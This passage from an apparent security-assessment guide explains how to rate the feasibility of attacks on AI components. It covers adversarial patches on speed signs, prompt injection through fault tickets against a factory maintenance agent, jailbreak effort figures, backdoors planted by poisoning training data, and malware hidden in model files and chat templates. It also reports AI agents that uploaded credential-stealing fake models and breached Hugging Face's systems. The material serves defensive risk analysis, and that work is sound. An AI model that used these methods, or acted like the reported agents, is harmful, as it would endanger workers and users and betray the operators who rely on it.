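If x is 50 percent and there are five stretches, the hiding attack succeeds 3 percent of the time and the appearing attack 97 percent. A laboratory that averages over single pictures would report 50 percent for both.

Wang and colleagues also printed the attacks, measured them outdoors on research models, and applied a more detailed version of these formulas for speeds of 25 to 35 mph. With full access to the target model, the success rates of the three hiding attacks fell from 56.8, 87.1 and 47.5 percent to 6.6, 45.1 and 5.2 percent. An appearing attack from one of the same papers reached 87.6 percent with full access and 64.2 percent when transferred to other models. An analyst who read only the hiding results could easily rate the feasibility of a fake-sign attack too low.

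Memory is probably not the whole explanation for the failures on the real cars. C1 showed no such memory and still resisted all six attacks, while C2 remembers stop signs and was the only car they fooled. The slow driving also favoured the cars. If a car needs one second to store a sign, 50 metres at 5 mph contain about 22 stretches, but at 30 mph there are fewer than four. A hiding attack with a 90 percent chance in each stretch would succeed 9 percent of the time at the lower speed and 68 percent at the higher one. (This treats the stretches as independent, which they may not be.)

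The study did not test attacks that make a car read 30 as 80. The effect of memory on these attacks depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If it does, the patch has to work in the last stretch before a speed limit sign; otherwise, it has to work in the first stretch, when the sign is still small in the picture. A manufacturer knows which rule its system uses, and an attacker can find out by buying a car and testing it with two printed signs.

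### Newer attacks

Ji and colleagues designed patches that follow the edge of a traffic sign and leave the digits clear, so that drivers are less likely to notice them. They report success rates of up to 90 percent with a limited number of queries. They also printed the patches and photographed them from various distances and angles, and the attack still worked. They attacked research sign-recognition models, so the result is better evidence of how long a patch could stay up unnoticed than of whether a commercial car would misread it.

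Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, placed an adversarial patch on a bus shelter's advertising panel and on a motorway billboard. They attacked three experimental systems in which a vision-language model (one that processes both images and text) recommends what the car should do. With the patch in view, the systems recommended the dangerous action in 73.5 to 76.0 percent of frames, compared with 3.8 to 6.3 percent without it. The errors lasted for an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames, or three to four seconds at two frames a second. A patch on the bus shelter comes into view 30 metres away, and a car at 30 km/h covers that distance in 3.6 seconds, so the failure can last for most of the approach.

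The attack was simulated and needed about 6,000 queries per patch. The researchers varied the brightness by only 10 percent in either direction while optimising the patch, much less than the difference between noon and dusk. The study adds advertising panels to the locations to consider when rating window of opportunity. Someone who rents a panel, or breaks into the computer that controls a digital one, doesn't have to touch a road sign or hide from passers-by.

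### What real attackers have done

Researchers had doubts about physical attacks from the start. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, one group wrote in 2017 that altered stop signs did not currently fool standard detectors. The same group then fooled one, but only by making large, visible changes to the sign.

Companies paid little attention to adversarial machine learning. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) contrasts more than 2,300 research papers in six years with a survey in which almost 90 percent of organisations said they were not equipped to protect their models. Industry attendees at a 2022 research seminar explained this gap by saying that real attackers guess.

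Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved gradients. They then obtained data on some 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

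Their explanation is that an attacker picks whichever working method takes the least money and effort. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners used 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Counting queries therefore leaves out the human work an attack takes. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four main security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

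On whether real attackers compute gradients, the researchers conclude, "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that no gradient-based intrusion is on record, but it cites their work rather than reporting a new search. It also concerns network intrusion detectors, which outsiders usually cannot query, whereas anyone can buy a car and query its models.

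Later work examined whether the attacks in research papers fit real products. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) compared the six most studied attacks with how practitioners use AI. They noted that researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is part of a larger system. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris examined eight supposedly real-world attacks and found that many involved no malicious attacker or ignored an easier way to do the same damage. One attack used a printed pattern on a hat, which defeats face recognition but makes the wearer conspicuous. Raff and colleagues still classed evasion without full knowledge of the model as "realistic" for an average company, and only white-box evasion as "impractical".

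The argument that attackers prefer easier methods can raise a feasibility rating. An attacker who wants a car to read a 30 sign as 80 could paste an ordinary printed 80 over the 30 instead of using an adversarial patch. A layman could do this in a day with a colour printer, so with moderate access the total is 4 points. Because the easiest path sets the threat scenario's rating, feasibility is high however difficult the adversarial patch is. The patch needs a separate rating only if the team is also interested in attacks that drivers wouldn't notice.

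### How ATLAS grades techniques

The non-profit research organisation MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies. Since September 2025 it has graded the techniques by how far people have seen them in use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three grades:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in research.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise (a simulated attack) or a demonstration on a realistic system.
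- Realized: a real attacker has used it in an incident.

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) announced a filter for these grades on the ATLAS website, along with more than 20 new case studies and monthly updates. The July 2026 data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), also includes the grades.

The technique "Evade AI Model" has the highest grade, Realized, according to PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the data. This grade does not show that anyone has attacked a car's camera, because MITRE's *Evade AI Model* defines the technique broadly enough to include getting malware past a virus scanner and using deepfakes to pass a biometric check.

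"Physical Environment Access", which means influencing a model through the place where its data comes from, is a closer match for the taped sign. PromptRiskDB lists both this technique and the related one of using physical objects against a model as Demonstrated. Its case study for the second technique, *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, describes a 2020 exercise in which MITRE's own red team made a commercial face identification service mistake one person for another.

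ATLAS grades are evidence about past use and do not convert into feasibility ratings. An easy attack can have the lowest grade because nobody has chosen to use it, and a very difficult one can have the highest because a wealthy state carried it out.

### Why there are so few recorded attacks

One possible reason is that attackers have little motive. Making a car speed earns a criminal nothing, and in many cars the sign reader only shows a symbol on the dashboard. As more cars adjust their speed to the signs they read, there will be more to gain from an attack, but the patch will be no harder to make.

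Attacks can also be missing from incident databases because nobody recognised them. After a crash, investigators would see a driver who was speeding, and the patch might be gone or look like graffiti. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* makes a similar complaint about AI security in general, that researchers mostly observe themselves and know little about how attackers target AI systems in the real world. Zenity is a security company and has an interest in saying so, but the point is reasonable.

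There may also have been few worthwhile targets. None of these three explanations makes an attack infeasible.

A fourth explanation, that the attacks are difficult, does bear on feasibility. Raff and colleagues think this is why nobody has observed white-box attacks in the wild, and the results on C1, C3 and C4 also suggest that hiding attacks are difficult. But a lack of incidents can't show which explanation is right, so the analyst should judge the difficulty from tests of the product. The records are more useful when they do show an attack. If someone has already carried out an attack on a comparable product, a feasibility rating of very low needs a good explanation.

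### Adjusting a laboratory result

An analyst who has only a laboratory result can adjust it by listing the experiment's assumptions, marking those that do not hold for the product, and then changing only the factors that the marked assumptions affect.

Suppose researchers have published a patch that makes a sign-reading model see 80 instead of 30. They had the model's parameters and photographed the printed patch in daylight. The attack starts with the same 8 points (high feasibility) as the earlier example of a printed patch: 1 for elapsed time, 3 for expertise and 4 for window of opportunity. The analyst then compares the experiment with the product:

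| Laboratory assumption | In this product | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker has the model's parameters | They are secret, but the attacker can query a bought camera | Elapsed time: 1 to 4 |
| Each photograph counts separately | The car adopts a limit only if its readings agree during the whole approach | Expertise: 3 to 6 |
| The patch stays on the sign | Also true on the road, where nobody checks the sign for weeks | none |
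| The test takes place in daylight | The car also drives in daylight | none |
| The camera is the only source | Also true, because the car has no stored map | none |

The total is now 14, so feasibility is medium. The secret parameters add no points under knowledge of the target, because the attacker does not need them. The attacker deals with the need for agreement between readings while designing the patch, so it adds no points under window of opportunity. If tests showed that the patch fools the product only in low evening sun, the window would be rated difficult and the total would rise to 20, making feasibility low.

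Some differences between the laboratory and the field stop the attack. If the car had a map that overrides the camera, the patch alone would no longer change the speed limit. The analyst should then write a new attack path that includes tampering with the map, and rate that path instead of adding points to the old one. Other differences help the attacker. If the laboratory counted a fake sign as successful only when the model detected it in most frames, the attack is easier on a car that keeps detected signs in memory than the published result suggests.

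Each change to a laboratory assumption needs evidence from the product. A test of the car's memory can be as simple as showing it a sign for a second, hiding the sign and driving past. Until someone has run such a test, the analyst should keep the assumption and its points.

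## Rating plain-language attacks on language-model components

An attack written in ordinary language needs no toolkit and often no skill beyond writing. Suppose a bottling plant uses a maintenance agent, a program built on a large language model. The agent reads fault tickets, service manuals and sensor logs, and it can order parts, change alarm limits and restart a conveyor. In the damage scenario, the conveyor starts while a worker is clearing a jam.

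### Users and third parties

A technician might try to get the agent to ignore its rules, such as the requirement that a second person approve a restart. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* classifies such attempts as direct prompt injection. An attempt to bypass the developer's safeguards against harmful output is usually called a jailbreak.

In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the instruction, for example in a ticket, and the attack happens when an unsuspecting technician asks for a summary of the morning's tickets. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists documents, tool results, tickets and web pages as carriers, which covers nearly everything a maintenance agent reads.

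The technician needs a login, but sees every reply and can rephrase at once. A technician could often press the start button in person, in which case the agent makes the attack no easier. The third party sees no replies, but can attack without a login if the plant accepts tickets through a public web form. The same attack text can also work in many places. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a developer's report on a model's tests), Anthropic gives the example of one email that compromises every agent asked to summarise it, across a thousand inboxes.

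Models seem to resist direct attacks, which come from users, better than indirect ones, which come from third parties. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99 percent of direct attacks and 97.13 percent of indirect ones. In August, an earlier model had failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks and 3.77 percent of indirect ones. TechRepublic points out that the August figures are shares of attempts in OpenAI's own test environments and don't give the probability of a breach in use.

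### A total of zero

On the ISO/SAE 21434 table, an attack scores 0 on every factor if a layman can carry it out in less than a day with public information, unlimited access and standard equipment. The total is 0, so its feasibility is rated high. The rating saturates because the high band runs up to 13 points, so an attack that takes far more effort is also rated high.

If anyone can submit a ticket, and the attacker needs only a laptop and public information, then only expertise and elapsed time can add points:

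| Effort of the easiest attack | Points | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Layman, ten minutes | 0 + 0 = 0 | high |
| Expert, seven hours | 6 + 0 = 6 | high |
| Expert, one month | 6 + 4 = 10 | high |
| Experts from several fields, one month | 8 + 4 = 12 | high |
| Layman, five weeks | 0 + 17 = 17 | medium |

An attack that takes a team of experts a month therefore rates as more feasible than one that takes a layman five weeks. Under these conditions, a defence changes the rating only if it withstands attack for more than a month.

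This matters when somebody has to justify a defence. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests, though they trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. A plant that installs a comparable filter will lose some legitimate requests too. If feasibility is high both with and without the filter, the TARA gives the plant no reason to accept that loss.

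Other scales have a similar problem. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) reports that scores for 56 attacks on language models hardly varied under four general schemes, including CVSS. Three language models scored the attacks, and the researchers reviewed the reasoning and averaged the results. Averaging and rounding also reduce differences between scores, so part of the finding may come from the method.

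### Attacks that do not saturate

Not every plain-language attack rates high. If the agent reads only tickets written on terminals inside the plant, access is difficult for an outsider (10). The outsider also needs a proficient attacker's skill (3) and a contractor's document about the ticket system (3). The total is 16, or medium feasibility.

An attack through a service manual could be harder still. If the agent accepts only manuals with the manufacturer's digital signature, the attacker needs a strictly confidential key (11), difficult access to the systems that hold it (10) and proficient skill (3). The total is 24, which is a low attack feasibility rating. All of these points come from the route into the agent, so they would be the same however weak the model was. They no longer apply if the agent also reads tickets from a public form, because the attacker will use the form instead.

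The remaining question is whether a model can resist attacks for long enough on its own. The available measurements are the hours experts spend on attacks and the success rates over repeated attempts.

### Hours of expert work

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a red team that tries to break the safeguards of leading models. AISI reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies, who leads the team, describes the time needed rising from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. In 2026, the team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

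A 40-fold improvement is substantial, but it does not change the time rating in the ISO/SAE table, because ten minutes and seven hours both fall under "up to 1 day".

An attack on the plant's agent would probably take even less than seven hours. Davies reports that a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, so developers have put their effort into a few dangerous topics. A command to restart a conveyor isn't harmful content in the usual sense, and a filter for weapons instructions is unlikely to stop it. If the plant runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on its own computers, the attack would probably be easier still, since Davies reports that such models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems.

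The hours experts need to find a jailbreak can overstate the effort an attacker needs, because the search can be automated. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a technique is public, an attacker may need only the skill to run it.

Bug bounties, in which a developer pays outsiders for weaknesses they find, produce much larger totals for testing time, which are easy to misread. Anthropic, for example, has opened a programme on the HackerOne platform for jailbreaks of Fable 5 that help with cyberattacks. Suppose 200 people each spend 15 hours on a bounty and nobody succeeds. The organiser can truthfully announce 3,000 hours of testing. An analyst who treats this as one attacker's working time would record over a year and assign 19 points, but no participant worked for more than two days, which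 scores 1 point at most. The result doesn't show whether one of them would have succeeded in a month.

### Success rates by number of attempts

System cards now report how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. Anthropic's September card covers several tests of indirect injection, including a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan with 1,804 fixed attacks in 37 scenarios. The attacks come from public competitions like the one Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe, and Gray Swan chose attacks that transferred well between models.

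Another test uses an adaptive attacker, a program that Gray Swan trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models and then ran against the newer ones. It gets 200 attempts per scenario. The card gives results with and without Anthropic's probes, which check incoming text for planted instructions before the model acts on it.

| Model | Fixed attacks: success within 1, 10 and 15 attempts | Adaptive attacker: scenarios broken without probes | Adaptive attacker: scenarios broken with probes |
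|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1%, 0.7%, 1.0% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4%, 3.6%, 4.8% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6%, 4.9%, 6.5% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 is the best of the three against fixed attacks, but Opus 5 is better against the adaptive attacker. Other developers' models did worse on the fixed attacks. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 9.2 percent for the strongest of them and between 24 and 53 percent for most. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 22 September.

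For Fable 5.1, the probes cut the share of successful attempts from 9.26 to 2.05 percent, and attacks succeeded in 13 fewer scenarios. But a program can make 200 attempts within a day, so elapsed time still scores 0 and the rating doesn't change.

Attack success also depends on what the agent operates. Within 15 attempts, the fixed attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1 percent of the time when the model controlled a graphical interface, 0.3 percent in coding and never when it called software tools directly. A plant agent that clicks through an old control program on a screen is therefore more vulnerable than one with a few well-defined commands. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

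The same article reports a 2.0 percent attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, while the September card reports 4.8 percent. The September results include nine scenarios and 670 attacks that Gray Swan added to the benchmark, which probably explain most of the difference. An analyst who cites such a figure should record the versions of both the benchmark and the model.

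Anthropic calls the adaptive test deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the target deployment and they risk detection with every attempt. This reasoning is fair for a company's private agent, but less so for a maintenance agent that a supplier sells to hundreds of plants, since an attacker may be able to get a copy and practise on it.

### Finer scales

The simplest remedy is to divide the first day into shorter bands. This helps only if the team also moves the limits between ratings, but a company that sets its own limits can no longer compare its ratings directly with a supplier's. Short times also vary by chance, since a tester who thinks of the right wording early may finish in an hour what takes a colleague all day.

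Counting attempts measures the defence more directly, but somebody has to pay for the tests and decide how many attempts a real attacker would get. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.6, when it controlled a graphical interface, succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on a single attempt and 78.6 percent by the 200th. If the plant's supervisor investigates after three odd tickets, the attacker's real chance of success is much closer to the first figure. Nobody can calculate one figure from the other by assuming independent attempts, because some scenarios are much weaker than others. Testers should also count distinct attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large number of findings may be one attack repeated.

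A team can also score discovery and exploitation separately, as smartcard evaluators do. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks is similar. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards*, it considers discoverability and ease of weaponization, as well as how much capability the jailbreak gives an attacker and how broadly. Scoring the two separately requires a second set of estimates for every attack path, and the exploitation score for plain-language attacks will nearly always be close to 0.

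The draft biometric standard ISO/IEC 25456 has finer time bands and separate phases, so we can try it on the plant's agent. The effort estimates below are assumptions. In each case, the ticket form is public, nobody checks the tickets, and a layman can copy a finished text in minutes.

| Defence | Easiest attack to discover | ISO/SAE 21434 | Draft ISO/IEC 25456: discovery + exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
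| None | layman, ten minutes | 0: high | 0 + 0 = 0: no rating |
| Simple filter | expert, seven hours | 6: high | 6 + 0 = 6: no rating |
| Strong filter | expert, 20 working days | 10: high | 11 + 0 = 11: Basic |

The draft scale separates the strong filter from the other two cases by only one level. It still gives the simple filter the same level as no filter, so saturation is milder but still present. The raw totals are more informative than the levels here, and a team could reasonably use them to compare filters.

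The zeros for exploitation mean that publishing the text can remove all 20 days of protection. Unlike a tape pattern on a sign, the text can also stop working overnight if the developer updates the filter. ThreatCluster reports that a new Anthropic classifier blocks over 99 percent of attempts to use one known weakness. A plant whose agent runs offline would not get such a fix until its next update.

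### Scoring the path to the conveyor

A language model's reply can injure someone only if a machine acts on it. OWASP, a software security foundation, has published AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents that starts from a CVSS score and adds factors for what the agent can do. The weaknesses it lists include agents that never pause for human verification before a risky action, and emergency stops that rely on software commands an agent can ignore.

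For the plant, the analyst can keep the ISO/SAE table and score everything that must happen before the conveyor moves with a worker in it. The planted text itself gets 0 points, so this approach also tests another remedy, which is to rate the language model as easy to attack by default and rely on limits to what it can do.

| Design | What the attacker needs besides the planted text | Total | Feasibility |
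|---|---|---|---|
| The agent restarts the conveyor directly | nothing | 0 | high |
| An operator approves the restart after reading the agent's summary | wording that also misleads the operator: proficient (3), up to a week (1) | 4 | high |
| A hard-wired guard cuts the motor's power while anyone is in the danger zone | tampering with the guard: difficult access (10), proficient (3), a contractor's wiring plan (3) | 16 | medium |

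Human approval adds very little to the total in this example because the operator relies on text that the attacker can influence. It would add more if the operator had to check the conveyor in person. The guard changes the rating because planted text can't switch it off, and the rating stays at medium even if the plant later changes to a weaker model. The analyst has to confirm that the agent can't disable the guard, for example through a maintenance mode. If the guard has already raised the total, the team shouldn't also use it to lower the impact rating.

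There are good reasons to treat the model as easy to attack. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP still ranks prompt injection first among risks to language-model applications, and The Decoder notes OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. For a component that can injure someone, assuming that the model is easy to attack seems the best starting point. The finer scales are then useful for choosing between models and filters.

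The default also has drawbacks. A supplier that makes its model harder to attack gets no credit in the rating, and it often can't score the full path because it doesn't know what machines each customer will connect. The plant also loses some of the agent's benefit. If every restart requires someone to inspect the conveyor, the agent can't clear a stoppage when nobody is on site.

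## Rating poisoned training data and compromised models

An attacker can also compromise the plant's maintenance agent before the plant buys it. They could publish text that ends up in the language model's training data, or upload an altered model that the agent's supplier downloads and builds on. Months later, a certain phrase in a fault ticket makes the agent restart the conveyor.

The ISO/SAE 21434 factors fit training data poisoning and model compromise badly because they are based on an attacker having access to a finished product. In these attacks, the attacker works while the product is still in development, usually can't test the attack on it, and can try again only when the developer retrains the model. Elapsed time is also ambiguous. If the attacker works for three days and the product ships a year later, the attack scores 1 point if only the work counts or 19 if the wait counts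 too. The analyst should count only the work, because waiting takes no effort. A feasibility rating also doesn't show that the attack reaches every unit that runs the model.

Breier and Hou leave supply-chain tampering out of their hardware method because the attacker's opportunity and the available evidence differ. They still expect a TARA to include it wherever it is credible.

### Scoring the path in four steps

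The rating is easier to justify if the analyst splits the path into steps. The attacker has to:

1. reach the data or model source
2. insert the change
3. get the change past filtering and testing
4. trigger the effect in the field.

For the first step, *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* distinguishes between access to raw data, finished training data, labels, the model and the whole pipeline. Someone who posts a picture on a website can influence only the raw data, while an employee of a labelling company can change labels.

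Breier and Hou set each factor to the level that the complete path requires. For poisoning, this means adding up the working time of the four steps before converting it to points, and taking the highest level of every other factor across the steps. Adding the steps' point totals instead would count the same expert several times. The drawback is that a path with two difficult points of access scores no higher than a path with one.

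None of the rating factors covers the chance that poisoned data is lost before it reaches the training set. The attacker can make up for losses by inserting more, so the analyst needs to know how much poisoned data a backdoor requires and how much of the inserted data gets through.

### How little data is enough

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment on this question up to then, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more training text, as is usual, and the largest received over 20 times as much as the smallest.

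The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but with 100, none did so reliably. A larger training set did not weaken the attack, even though 250 documents were only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

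This backdoor is simple and does little harm by itself. The study did not test whether it survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic notes that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

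A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into command-line agents. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical notes and stated that a certain trigger called for a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script.

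With 0.1 percent of the training data poisoned (about 500,000 documents), the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test prompts. The trigger was a type of file path that occurs naturally on the victim's computer. A rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to plant, worked on only 10.5 percent of prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4 percent, though this result comes from a single training run. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so capability tests do not reveal the poisoning.

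Clean training helped more in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026). Poisoning 2 percent of the 4,500 examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests made the attack succeed over 90 percent of the time, but clean training on people's preferences between answers then deactivated the backdoor. The same kind of training only reduced Hu and colleagues' result from 92.0 to 91.3 percent.

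The effect of model size is also unclear. Hu and colleagues' attack worked better on larger models, but in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that larger models kept less of a planted opinion, such as a preference for Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, 0.1 percent poison raised the preference by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean instruction training. An analyst therefore can't assume that post-training removes a backdoor, or that 250 documents are enough to plant a dangerous one.

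### Getting poison into public data

Anthropic considers access to the training set a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated the cost of that access in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can replace its pictures. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of a dataset with about 400 million images. In a local test, replacing 1,000 images made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60 percent of the time.

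Attackers could also poison training data through Wikipedia. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but an attacker who makes an edit just before a scheduled snapshot gets it into the copy that developers download.

Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the domain attack. The $60 figure is now mainly of historical interest, because six of the ten datasets they studied have since adopted the integrity checks they recommended. These checks use a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that no longer matches if somebody changes the file. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared still lack hashes, so the analyst should check whether the team's dataset has them.

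Graf and colleagues studied attacks that insert comments on other people's web pages, which they simulated on stored pages instead of posting anything. About 3.4 percent of pages had comments, 71.9 percent of inserted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those pages passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives a random page a 0.13 percent chance of meeting all three conditions.

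An attacker can skip pages without comments, which leaves a chance of about 4 percent per comment. Combining this with the other studies gives a rough idea of the work:

| Poisoned documents in the training set | Result | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | gibberish after a trigger, before post-training (Souly and colleagues) | about 6,300 |
| 2,500 | harmful command on 1.4% of prompts, after post-training (Hu and colleagues) | about 63,000 |
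| 500,000 | harmful command on 92.7% of prompts, with a natural trigger, after post-training (Hu and colleagues) | about 12.6 million |

These numbers are probably too low. Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 38 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens (word fragments). The survival rates also come from a single open pipeline, and websites may block automated posting.

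Suppose a proficient attacker (3) plants the gibberish backdoor by posting comments for up to a month (4), using public information and standard equipment (0 each). Access is moderate (4) because the comments have to stay up until a crawler collects them. The total is 11, so feasibility is high. If a harmful command needs so many comments that posting them takes over a month, elapsed time scores 17 and the total rises to 24, which makes feasibility low.

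Some people already publish content meant to poison training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tests the output of tools such as Poison Fountain, a web service that supplies poisoned content, against the filters developers use to clean their data.

### Malicious files on model-sharing sites

Reported supply-chain incidents mostly involve ordinary malware disguised as a model. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The scan found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total.

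Two of the models contained a Windows program for controlling the victim's computer remotely. The attacker had put it after the last block of parameters, in a part of the file that model-loading software never reads. Days later, the attacker changed the chat template, a small script, stored in the model file, that prepares each prompt. The new template instructed the model to begin every answer with a command that unpacks and starts the hidden program. The attacker hoped users would copy this command.

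A second attacker's templates targeted agents. When the user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template inserted a fake instruction to download and run a script. Pillar Security had demonstrated hidden instructions in chat templates in July 2025, little more than a year before the attack appeared in real files. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that Hugging Face has disabled the five models but a copy of one remained on Ollama, another distribution site.

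ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that the security company JFrog discovered in November. An AI agent had uploaded a credential-stealing program disguised as a version of the Llama model. The agent tested it on its own machine and published its own keys. Its second fake model had no parameters, but Hugging Face showed no warning about it. The site disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims.

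The site itself is also a target. According to Underhill (2026), Hugging Face disclosed in July that an autonomous AI agent had breached its production infrastructure.

None of these reports describes a backdoor in a model's learned parameters. This is only weak evidence that such backdoors are rare, because Düzgün's scan looked for suspicious templates and extra bytes and could not have detected one.

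### Hidden code and learned backdoors

Hidden code and a learned backdoor can arrive in the same download, but they need separate attack paths. Hidden code runs on the computer of whoever loads the file. In the case JFrog found, a configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python code, which ran before the computer read any parameters if the user had allowed code from the repository to run. A team can switch that permission off. It can also use the Safetensors format, whose loader rejects files with extra bytes, or rebuild the file without those bytes.

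A learned backdoor survives all of this because it consists of parameters like any others in the model. Düzgün's cleaning tool, for example, leaves the parameters unchanged. The team can replace a malicious chat template with its own, but it can't identify the few parameters that make the conveyor restart.

If a team loads files from unknown publishers and lets those files run code, an attack using hidden code might score 3 for a proficient attacker, 1 for a week's work and 4 for moderate access. The total of 8 means high feasibility. If the team blocks such code, the analyst removes the attack path instead of adding points to it.

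The 8 points cover only getting onto a developer's computer. To injure someone, the attacker must then alter the product's software or model, and the analyst has to include those steps in the rating. A learned backdoor, by contrast, goes into the product with the model.

### Window of opportunity at the source

For poisoning, the first question is how easily the attacker can reach the source, since they may never touch the product during development. The following levels are suggestions for the four most common sources:

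| Source | Easier access | Harder access |
|---|---|---|
| Public web data | The attacker's own pages: easy (1). Comments on other people's pages: moderate (4) | A stored copy with verified hashes: no access after the date of the copy |
| Purchased labels | Anonymous online workers: moderate (4) | Identified staff at one contractor: difficult (10) |
| Fleet data | Cars upload pictures automatically: moderate (4) | Engineers request pictures of a few selected scenes: difficult (10) |
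| Downloaded base model | The team accepts any publisher: moderate (4) | The team accepts only signed files from one known publisher: difficult (10) |

Using a stored copy of the data protects against new attackers, but the copy may already be poisoned. For labels, Souly and colleagues point out that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, although researchers have studied the feasibility of this attack less than that of web poisoning.

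When a fleet of cars collects the training data, the attacker can put stickers on signs that the cars pass, but doesn't choose the labels. If a person correctly labels a stickered 30 speed limit sign as 30, the model learns from the picture to ignore the sticker. The attack becomes more plausible if software creates the labels from something the attacker can influence, such as the speed at which cars pass the sign.

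A model from an unknown publisher gets a moderate rating because the file has to stay online until the team chooses it. A rating of difficult is more realistic if the attacker wants to reach one particular supplier, which may never download the file.

### Two cases in points

Suppose a carmaker buys labelled pictures to train its sign-reading model and has a second person check every label. An attacker at the picture supplier wants the model to read any sign with a yellow sticker as 80. Pictures of 30 signs labelled 80 would fail the check, so the attacker adds stickers to pictures of 80 signs and slightly distorts the digits, so that the model learns to rely on the sticker. The checker accepts these pictures because their labels are correct.

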